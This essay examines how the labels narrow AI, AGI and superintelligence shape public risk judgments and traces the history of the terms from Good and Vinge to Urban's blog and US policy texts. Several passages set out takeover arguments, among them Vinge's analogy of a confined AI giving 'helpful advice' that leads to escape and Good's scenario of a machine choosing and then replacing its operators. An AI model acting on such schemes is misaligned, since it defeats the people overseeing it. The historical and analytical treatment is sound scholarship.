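# How the categories narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence shape public judgments of AI risk

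## The three categories and how they could affect judgments of danger

People often sort artificial intelligence (AI) into three kinds. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Writers commonly present the three as stages, and many of the most serious warnings about AI concern the later ones. Since 2018, researchers have used surveys, experiments and interviews to study what the public thinks of AI's dangers, and some of this work bears on whether the categories themselves affect those views.

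Stockfish, a chess program, is narrow AI. It beats every human player, but a programmer would have to rewrite it before it could play draughts. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) treats this as typical of narrow AI, since someone generally has to reprogram or reconfigure such a system before it can perform as well in a slightly different context or task. An AGI could take on new tasks without this help. It might keep a company's accounts and then learn to run a laboratory, doing both as well as a competent professional. A superintelligence would outperform the best physicists at physics, the best negotiators at negotiation, and the best people at almost every other kind of mental work.

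Specialists disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI. One requires flexible intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Another requires performing "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans", which is close to what other people call superintelligence.

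The terms began among specialists. They become folk categories when people without specialist training use them to sort AI systems and draw conclusions, such as that a program can't do much harm because it is only narrow. *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) opens with the example of whales, which look and swim like fish but are not fish. Someone who classes whales as fish is using a folk category, which helps in guessing where a whale lives but not how it breathes. A folk category may also match the experts' version, because "folk" describes who uses the category and what for, not whether it is any good.

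### Breadth and performance

The sequence from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence combines two measurements, performance and generality. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them in a grid for classifying AI systems. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance, so raising the target makes the same system count as narrower.

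Chess programs show that an AI can far exceed human ability at one task while remaining narrow. A beginner's chess rating is about 800 points and a professional's is about 2200. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives the highest human rating as 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and the best program's rating in July 2020 as 3558. Under the standard rating formula, that 676-point gap gives the program an expected score of about 98 percent, though the figure is rough because the ratings come from separate pools of players. By July 2020, programs had been improving within the superhuman range for at least 14 years, but they still only played chess. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a similar example to explain the grid, classifying AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

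Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, warns against using "human-level AI" as another name for AGI, because narrow systems already exceed people in many domains and one can imagine a system with general intelligence well below a human's.

Moving from narrow AI to AGI adds breadth, and moving from AGI to superintelligence keeps that breadth and raises performance. A system that is superhuman at only one task has no category of its own, so it is classed as narrow AI, along with spam filters. This matters for judgments of danger because that task could be finding flaws in the software that runs hospitals.

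According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think even the two-way grid is too coarse because it treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they propose five levels instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says the grid is based on a view of intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. On that view, the technology doesn't divide into exactly three kinds, so if the public sees three, the number comes from the vocabulary.

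### How a label could change a judgment

Psychologists have known for decades that the name of a thing affects what people infer about its hidden properties. Gelman and Markman showed 20 Stanford undergraduates sets of three pictures. In one set, captions described a flamingo as a bird whose heart has only a right aortic arch, and a bat as having only a left one. The third picture showed a blackbird, which was also called a bird but looked more like the bat. Students had to decide which arch the blackbird's heart has. Across all the sets, they chose the answer that matched the shared name rather than the similar appearance 86 percent of the time, and they felt confident in their answers.

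Four-year-olds based their answers on the name 68 percent of the time. Children in a control group, who were asked the question without any facts to reason from, did no better than guessing.

One comparison in the experiment changed only the label and kept the pictures and facts the same, which is close to what a researcher studying opinion about AI would want. The children saw a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark that looked rather like the dolphin. The experimenter told them that the fish breathes underwater and the dolphin comes up for air, and then asked about the shark. One randomly chosen group heard the shark called a "fish", and another heard it called a "dolphin". Across all the picture sets, children gave the third object the property of the one it did not resemble in 68 percent of cases when those two shared a label, but in only 12 percent when the third object shared a label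 with the one it resembled.

The effect has limits that matter for AI. When Gelman and Markman used different words for the same kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", children still reasoned from the kind more often than chance, so the inference does not depend on hearing the same word. The property being judged also matters. When asked about things that depend on size or shape, such as an animal's weight, the children as a group reasoned from the kind no more often than chance, though a few insisted that a big fish weighs the same as a little one. People have ideas, however crude, about which properties go with a kind. A label can change their judgment about AI only if they already believe that danger, or obedience, is one of those properties.

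The animal studies also cannot settle whether the public reasons about AI as it does about animals or as it does about ordinary artifacts such as chairs. Gelman and Markman tested only natural kinds, such as animals and minerals, and they assume that adults expect much less hidden structure from artifacts. AI is an artifact, but an unusual one, since most people cannot see how it works and researchers keep discovering new things about it.

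Psychologists have also studied why some technologies frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues had people rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine characteristics of risk. The ratings reflected two factors, which the researchers called dread and unknown risk. Dread was high for hazards that people fear at gut level and see as catastrophic and probably fatal. Unknown risk was high for hazards seen as new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with an online sample and found nearly the same ranking of risks and the same two factors. Dread had more influence than in 1978, and it depended more on whether a risk seems involuntary and uncontrollable. Participants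 gave nuclear power an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people.

AI was not on the list, but a superintelligent machine would probably score high on dread, because nobody could control it, and on unfamiliarity, because nobody has seen one. A spam filter would score low on both. In all research of this type, the same people rate both dread and risk, so a person who already thinks a technology is dangerous may call it dreadful for that reason.

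The last idea from psychology, psychological distance, gives the least certain predictions. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) propose that people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them in time, space or social relationship, or that are hypothetical. For example, someone may think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of love, but be thinking about which shoes to wear the day before. For most people, AGI and superintelligence are both hypothetical and far in the future. How this affects fear is less clear. An abstract danger may seem too vague to worry about, or it may frighten people more because they don't consider the practical obstacles.

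Attempts to repeat the basic finding have found much smaller effects. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose whether to describe everyday actions abstractly, by their purpose, or concretely, by their steps. For distance in time, the original study had reported a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations, but the new estimate was 0.08. For distance in space, the estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Making an event less likely, the manipulation closest to the case of hypothetical AI, had an effect of 0.03.

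Defenders of the theory have replied in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They criticize the project for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak manipulations of distance, and they report a reanalysis and a new experiment that both find an effect of distance in time. Some of these criticisms could matter a good deal, and the dispute is unresolved. Even so, an effect this hard to reproduce is weak support for claims about AI. The link from distance to concern, which the four experiments did not test, is also doubtful. Climate campaigners have long tried to make the danger feel closer, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* reports little evidence that this works on its own and notes that many of the supporting findings are correlations.

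### Four predictions

If the three categories affect how the public judges AI, four predictions should hold. The first three come mostly from research on labels and dread. Distance is at most an extra reason to expect the second.

1. **People will rate higher categories as more dangerous.** Each step up the sequence describes something less familiar and harder to control. This is the easiest prediction to confirm and the least informative, since a more powerful machine would probably worry people under any name.

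2. **People will treat present AI as safe because it is "narrow".** The difficulty is in the word "because". Someone may feel relaxed about a chatbot after using it every day for a year, with no thought of categories. Support would have to come from people who give narrowness as their reason, or from worry that falls when researchers call a system narrow. If people who accept the label worry just as much about jobs or fraud, the prediction fails.

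3. **People will place loss of control only at the top.** Here being controllable works like breathing underwater, as a property that comes with the kind. The prediction fails if many people expect to lose control of an AGI, or of the systems they use now. The belief would also be a risky one to hold. A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, points out that Stockfish crushes every human player and still misjudges some positions in ways a beginner can see. Its author argues that an AI could likewise have obvious gaps and still be capable of taking over the world.

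4. **People will answer differently when the label changes and the description does not.** This is the shark experiment applied to AI.

The relabelling test is the most important because the other three predictions cannot show whether a person who fears "superintelligence" is reacting to the category or simply to the thought of a machine cleverer than everyone alive. If answers stay the same when only the label changes, the categories may be little more than convenient names for fears that people would have anyway.

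### What each kind of study can show

Some surveys describe a category before asking about it. For example, a polling firm might explain that AGI means AI able to do most jobs as well as a person, then ask how worried people are about it. With a good sample, such a survey can estimate how many people in a country are worried and track that number over the years. It cannot separate the label's effect from the explanation's, because everyone received both. Asking the same people about superintelligence too does not solve this problem, because the label and the described ability change together. These surveys can therefore test whether people rate higher categories as more dangerous, but they provide little evidence about why.

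A wording experiment randomly gives people different terms for the same thing. One group might read about "AGI" and the other about "advanced software", with an identical list of what the system can do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the words. If the researchers leave out the list, the groups may picture different machines, and the experiment shows that the term matters without showing why. The outcome measure can also be misleading. In one of their four experiments, Calderon and colleagues found an effect of social distance that ran against the theory, but it vanished once they adjusted for how positive or negative the answer options sounded. When researchers find no effect, the manipulation may have been too weak to notice, which is one of the criticisms of Calderon and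 colleagues' project.

Interviews let people talk in their own words, so they are the best way to learn whether anyone brings up the three categories unprompted, and whether and how people get from "it's only narrow" to "so it's safe". They usually involve too few people to show how common a view is, and the reason someone gives for being unworried is weak evidence of the cause, because they may have found the reason afterwards. But interviews can reveal that people rarely use a term on their own, which a wording experiment would miss. Such a term can change answers a lot in an experiment and still have little effect on public opinion.

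## Where the three terms came from, 1965 to 2007

The three terms arose separately. The idea of superintelligence goes back to a statistician in the 1960s who was working out what would follow from a machine smarter than any human. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about future wars, and an AI researcher who had not seen that paper later chose the same phrase as a book title. "Narrow AI" was a name for the work most of his colleagues were doing. The terms "strong" and "weak" AI come from a philosophical argument about whether a program can have a mind, though people often use them to mean general and narrow AI.

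### The machine that designs machines

The worry that machines will overtake people is older than the three terms. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who wanted people to destroy every machine before machines came to rule them. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines able to think and learn would quickly outstrip human powers and, at some stage, "take control".

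The statistician I. J. Good marked off a particular class of machine by what it could do. According to a note of his that the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, he first presented the material in talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The published version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and its best-known argument takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
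2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step almost follows from the definition, because if people managed to build the first such machine, a better designer than any person should be able to improve on it. Good thought the fourth step, the explosion, was unquestionable, but it fails if improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Suppose the first redesign adds 50 points to a machine that scores 100, the second adds 25, the third 12.5, and so on. The machines would keep improving but never reach 200.

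The argument also depends on only one of the abilities in Good's definition. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process, although it would count as narrow AI on the grid of Morris and colleagues.

Good saw danger both in the machine and in not having it. In the paper's first sentence, he states that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His condition about control comes at the end of the argument, where it is easy to leave out. The website organism.earth, on its page of quotations from the paper, cuts the sentence off just before it, so readers there see the promise of a last invention without the condition. The same page includes Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

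Good was blunter in other writings. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 paper in which Good already described the explosion and thought it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was answering those who proposed to keep control of the power switch. He argued that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He therefore wanted people to watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

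Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he quoted Good's passage, including its condition, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. He called this event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point, and he listed human extinction as one possible result.

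Vinge argued that control, which Good had made a condition, would fail. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that ratio, the masters would get through about half a minute's worth of thinking in a year. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would work no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous models.

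The confinement argument depends on the masters acting on the prisoner's advice, which they would have to do to get any use from the prisoner. Because it is an argument from analogy, it doesn't show that every way of checking the advice would fail.

Vinge's category was also wider than AI. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biology. He usually wrote "superhuman" and used the word "superintelligence" only in passing.

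*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

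Most of the paper estimates when computers would be powerful enough. Bostrom took the brain to have about 100 billion neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry some 100 signals a second at 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives roughly 10^17 operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who scaled up from the human retina, estimated 10^14. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10^12. If computing speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom used this to make a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, though in a 2008 postscript he explained that he put its probability below one half.

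The paper also presented human-level AI as the stage before superintelligence. Vinge had remarked that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could surely build a cleverer one shortly afterwards. Bostrom devoted a section to this claim and gave several reasons for it. Human-level AIs would help to build better AIs, and faster chips would speed up their thinking even if nobody improved the software. Funding would jump as each improvement became more valuable, and one AI could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it has no human-level stage.

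Bostrom spent about a paragraph on danger, within a discussion of whether people would choose to build superintelligence. He expected economic and military demand to overpower any resistance to AI below the human level. At or above that level, he thought strong political opposition was conceivable, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy "and even to the survival" of the human species. This guess about public opinion resembles the prediction that people will rate higher categories as more dangerous. He called it a contentious question whether programmers could guarantee an obedient or at least harmless superintelligence, and did not pursue it further.

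Bostrom gave the word a fixed meaning, though he did not coin it. In August 1998 he posted a nearly identical definition to a mailing list, in an FAQ on superintelligence. These were small audiences of specialists and enthusiasts, and the wider public learned the term mainly after his 2014 book.

### What "strong" and "weak" first meant

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms strong and weak AI. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, partly because it lets researchers test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program is a mind that literally understands things, and that its program explains how people think. Searle had no objection to weak AI but set out to refute strong AI.

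Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a story said that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, the program could infer that he didn't eat it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English for matching one set of symbols with another. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything the program does without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

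One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and apply them in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a man who runs a second system in his head might not have access to what it understands. Searle considered a version of this objection and accused its supporters of assuming understanding merely because the answers were right.

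Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect. This matters for judgments of danger because it means his argument sets no limit on what a program can do. On his account, a machine could design weapons better than any engineer and still understand no more than an adding machine. His argument concerns neither danger nor breadth of ability. "Weak AI" in his sense doesn't mean a feeble or specialised machine, because the term doesn't refer to a kind of machine.

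Searle restated the distinction for general readers in *Scientific American* in 1990, again as a difference between two approaches to AI. Other writers soon used "strong" and "weak" in different senses. In 1993 Vinge called a mind like a human's but much faster "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for one that was better in kind. He pointed out that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to a single human insight. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that past disappointments did not show that "strong AI is dead". He used the term to mean machines as capable as people, since he had explicitly set consciousness aside.

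Later writing conflates the senses. Bess (2020) uses the old phrase in the title *Plan B for Strong AI* and discusses the blurring line between narrow AI and AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities.

The double meaning can mislead even careful readers. Vinge listed Searle's argument among the reasons the Singularity might never come. But even if Searle is right, machines without minds could still do everything Vinge feared, including talking their way out of confinement. Someone who hears that philosophers have refuted strong AI could make the same mistake and conclude that no machine will ever rival people at their work.

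### A general replacement for the human brain

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper prepared for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud asked how fully automatic production would affect relations between armed states. Most of the paper concerns assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. A country whose assemblers doubled in number every fifteen minutes could multiply its arsenal within hours. A rival that started one doubling late would be outnumbered two to one, so each side would feel pressure to start first, and perhaps to strike first.

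Mark Gubrud thought that AI could produce the same crisis even if nobody ever built an assembler. People had always limited the pace of an arms race, because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. What the machinery of war still lacked was "a general replacement for the human brain". He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that met all of these conditions:

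- It rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed.
- It can acquire general knowledge and reason with it.
- It is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain, so Searle's question did not apply. His criterion was whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

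Gubrud's definition does not separate AGI from superintelligence, since it covers both machines that rival the brain and machines that surpass it. He doubted that the two would be distinct in practice, because a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would also calculate instantly, never tire and multiply as fast as factories could build it. He expected real systems to take unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence.

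Gubrud also described a different danger from Vinge's. His war machine is frightening because it carries out orders without delay or resistance. He knew Vinge's paper and mentioned the argument that machines would inevitably escape human control, but he was more afraid that rival states might build transcendent technology for war against each other. Someone who shared this view would rate AGI as extremely dangerous without expecting anyone to lose control of it. A survey with questions only about loss of control would not record that person's fear.

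The phrase did not catch on. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers, arrived at it again while editing a book about attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The blog post *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) quotes Goertzel as recalling that this happened in "2002 or so". The book's working title was "Real AI". In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel said he knew this was too provocative, because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt it lacked pizzazz, but nobody offered anything better.

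In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls learning of Gubrud's earlier use a few years later. In the interview he said Gubrud had used the term in passing, which understates its role in the paper, since the paper defines the term and has a section on the subject. Some of Goertzel's dates are also inexact. He remembered the book coming out in 2005, but the publisher's page for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) gives November 2006 for the hardcover and 2007 for the copyright. His "In 2002 or so" may also be inexact.

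The editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, believed their work had no name before, and wrote that "in this book we christen it" AGI. It differed from ordinary AI research in its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. They therefore used AGI primarily as the name of a research programme, which helped scattered people recognise one another as colleagues. Gubrud made the earliest known use of the term, but it spread because of Legg's suggestion, the book and the conferences that followed. By March 2008 Bostrom was using it too, noting in his postscript that interest in AGI research had grown somewhat.

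### Narrow AI, the work of everybody else

Researchers who called their own work general needed a name for the rest of the field. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the vast bulk of the field was concerned with "what might be called 'narrow AI'". They meant programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or proving theorems. They granted that some of these programs were extremely successful. They wrote that the field had originally focused on general intelligence, but that few researchers still worked on it directly because it had proved so difficult.

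*Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a later collection by members of the AGI community, recounts how early failures made mainstream researchers wary of overambitious projects, so they turned to problems in single domains. Some of them thought this made the field more rigorous, because theorems and experiments replaced intuition and toy examples. "Narrow" was thus a description used by people who thought the field had lost too much by specialising, while a researcher working on medical diagnosis might simply have called the same work AI.

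In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI in practice as a system that can reflect on itself, learn and adapt creatively. He disliked the rival label "human level intelligence", which was appearing at workshops within mainstream AI conferences.

By then Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster, had brought "narrow AI" to a much larger readership in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used the term for systems that match or exceed people at a specific function that once required human intelligence. Its counterpart was "strong AI", by which he meant AI at the human level and beyond, so Searle's phrase again referred to capability. Kurzweil was famously optimistic, but he warned that no purely technical safeguard would hold against a hostile strong AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around the precautions of a lesser one. It is hard to establish whether he or the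 AGI researchers used "narrow AI" first, since the researchers had been working on their book for some years and "narrow" is an ordinary word for anything specialised.

Both definitions of narrow AI concern only the range of a system's abilities, so a person can't conclude from either one that a narrow program is harmless. The examples in the 2007 chapter include driving a car and diagnosing disease, where a mistake can kill.

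Pennachin and Goertzel were separating two kinds of research project, so their contrast did not require a third category either. Kurzweil had similarly separated two kinds of AI, and Bostrom, in 1998, two levels of ability. Tim Urban's 2015 essay combined the AGI researchers' description of their field with Bostrom's forecast, presenting narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence to a mass readership as successive stages.

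## How the three terms became one sequence and reached the public, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea he had defined for specialists in 1998 to general readers. Most of the book concerns the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that people will someday build a machine at about the human level and argues that the transition from there would probably be fast. He surveys the AI of the day near the beginning, but only as background, so his sequence has two stages and does not include narrow AI.

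James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, had addressed the same readers a year earlier in *Our Final Invention*. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter reprinted by the website io9, he uses the abbreviations AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) to tell the story of I. J. Good. Good had remarked that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. In Barrat's version, ASI costs "a few dollars more". Barrat also found a 1998 note in which Good took back the first sentence of his famous paper, on human survival, because he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction".

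*Our Final Invention*, a review on Scientific American's blog network of the book of the same name, adds the abbreviation ANI, for artificial narrow intelligence. The reviewer explains ANI and AGI as researchers' terms and calls AI with greater-than-human intelligence "superintelligence". All three categories therefore appeared together in a piece for a general audience before Urban wrote about them. The reviewer places the danger earlier in the sequence than Urban later did, treating AGI as "the big transformative concern" rather than ANI, which can outsmart people at only one thing.

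In *Artificial Intelligence, Where We Are*, a post on a technology company's blog, Haider (2017) credits Barrat with inventing the three categories but offers no evidence. The terms have older, separate origins, so at most Barrat was the first to group them. Urban knew Barrat's work, because his essay cites a survey by Barrat and borrows Barrat's joke about vampires. He probably took the abbreviations from Barrat too, but this is undocumented.

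### Urban's road from ANI to ASI

On 22 January 2015, Tim Urban published the first part of his essay *The artificial intelligence revolution* (Urban, 2015) on Wait But Why, his blog that explains large subjects with jokes and stick figures. Urban begins with the confusion caused by people using "AI" for phone calculators, self-driving cars and something that might one day transform the world. To clear this up, he sorts AI by "caliber". ANI specialises in one area. AGI is as smart as a human "across the board". For ASI, he quotes Bostrom's 1998 definition.

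Urban's word "caliber" refers to a single measurement, so it merges breadth and performance into one scale from low to high. He also widens the top category, ASI, to include a computer "just a little smarter than a human", although the definition he has just quoted requires one that is much smarter. This leaves no gap between AGI and ASI, so any AGI that improves at all becomes an ASI. He gives "weak AI" and "strong AI" as other names for ANI and AGI, which spread the old confusion with Searle's terms to a far larger audience.

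Urban then turns the categories into a story, in which the AI revolution is "the road from ANI, through AGI, to ASI" and people may or may not survive it. Each new narrow system helps build the first stretch. The second stretch is Good's intelligence explosion, which the essay's second part, Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), draws as a staircase. A machine might need years to climb from a chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours to climb another once it stood two steps above people, so on this account AGI lasts hardly any time.

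Urban writes in the essay's section *Where We Are Currently* that the ANI systems of the time "aren't especially scary". He says that a faulty one might, at worst, knock out a power grid, cause a nuclear plant to malfunction or set off a financial crash like that of 2010, which briefly erased $1 trillion of market value. He calls these isolated catastrophes and holds that ANI cannot threaten humanity's existence. His reasoning is close to the second of the four predictions, that people will treat present AI as safe because it is narrow.

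Urban thinks the danger begins at the last stage. "AGI isn't the tripwire, ASI is", he writes in the second part, and he thinks crossing it would probably lead either to human extinction or to a kind of immortality. But the only measurement of expert worry in this part of the essay concerns AGI, which he treats as the step before the danger. It comes from a 2013 survey of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the average respondent put the chance of a good or extremely good outcome at 52 percent, a bad or extremely bad one at 31 percent and a neutral one at 17 percent. Urban acknowledges that the survey asked about AGI and guesses that a question about ASI would have drawn fewer neutral answers.

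Urban's date for ASI is also partly a guess. The experts' median year for an even chance of AGI was 2040. Asked how long ASI would take after that, they gave a 10 percent chance to two years or less and a 75 percent chance to thirty years or less. Urban guessed that they would have given a 50 percent chance to 20 years or less, and added 20 years to 2040 to get 2060. A straight line between the two answers gives about 19 years, so the guess was reasonable, but no expert had made it. He labelled it an estimate, but when he later spoke at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, the school's online journal, Knowledge at Wharton, reported that he had quoted 2060 as the median expert prediction. The survey answers also do not fit the staircase well, since most of these experts expected the last step, from AGI to ASI, to take years or decades.

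### From a blog post to a bill in Congress

The essay spread first through personal recommendations. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, recommended it to readers of a long-running link blog on 4 February. Four days later Rafael (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, copied the three calibers word for word because he thought it best to agree on "a common vocabulary" first. In March, Futurist Gerd (2015), a professional speaker on the future, called it essential reading in *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also recommended it that year. By November 2017, Wait But Why had more than 1.5 million unique visitors a month and over 550,000 email subscribers, according to tim.blog (2017). Those figures cover the whole blog nearly three years after the essay, so they give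 only a rough idea of how many people could have seen the categories there.

At Wharton, Urban told the audience about ANI, AGI and ASI, and Knowledge at Wharton introduced ANI with the words "Experts classify today's AI as". A reader of that article would assume the scheme came from the AI field. Haider's post credits Urban by name. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded an audio version of Urban's *The AI Revolution* as one of its course readings. All three cases have a documented link to the essay.

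Many other explainers resemble Urban's, without clear evidence that they drew on it. TechTalks' *What is narrow, general and super artificial intelligence* (2017) names the same three "flavors", gives the same definition from Bostrom, and repeats a complaint by the computer scientist John McCarthy that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. Urban uses both quotations within a few paragraphs of each other, which suggests that TechTalks may have drawn on him, but it doesn't credit him and both were easy to find elsewhere. A course page on the Open University's platform, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Types*, has learners distinguish "Narrow, General, and Super Intelligence". A post in Springer Nature's online research communities, *From ANI to AGI and ASI*, calls the three "major stages". By the time such pages appeared, their writers could have found the scheme in dozens of places.

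The US government set out its own version of the sequence in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council. The report described remarkable progress in Narrow AI, a "notional future" General AI, and super-intelligent machines that might follow through an intelligence explosion. Urban had described the step from narrow to general AI as a road that gained a new brick every week, but the Council described it as "a broad chasm". It argued that decades of attempts to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway, and that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. It agreed with private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away.

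The Council thought fears of a distant superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". Its stronger argument, which did not depend on distance, was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: tackle existing security, privacy and safety risks and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. This holds only if the later dangers need no early measures of their own. A limit on how fast companies may develop AI, for instance, would make sense if the fears were justified but very little otherwise. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) reported the conclusion and the estimate of decades.

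Fourteen months later, members of Congress introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, which would have set up an advisory committee on AI. Its definitions clearly draw on the White House report. The bill illustrates narrow AI with the same four examples in the same order, from strategic games to image recognition, and it too calls AGI a "notional future" system whose behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's. The one substantive change is that the bill required this level across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors", while the report required it across the full range of cognitive tasks. Under the bill's definition, a machine that could do every job but lacked human-level social behaviour would not count as AGI.

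The bill does not mention superintelligence. The committee was to study many topics, including jobs, bias, privacy and legal rights, but not loss of control. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a legal commentary, took the word "notional" to mean that AGI was not happening any time soon and found the distinction "nice but unnecessary". The Senate version died after its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to the US Congress record. The borrowing is as clear here as in Rafael's blog post, and it was from one government text to another, without Urban as an intermediary.

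### What the explainers teach about danger

These texts are evidence of what people could have read, but not of what they believed after reading them. They also differ on where the danger lies.

| Text | Narrow or present AI | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Not the main concern | The main concern | Could solve every problem or kill everyone |
| Urban | Isolated catastrophes at worst | The step before the danger | Extinction or immortality |
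| National Science and Technology Council | Security, privacy and safety risks to tackle now | At least decades away | Little impact on current policy |
| TechTalks | A threat to many jobs | No danger named | Possibly the end of humanity, possibly great benefits |

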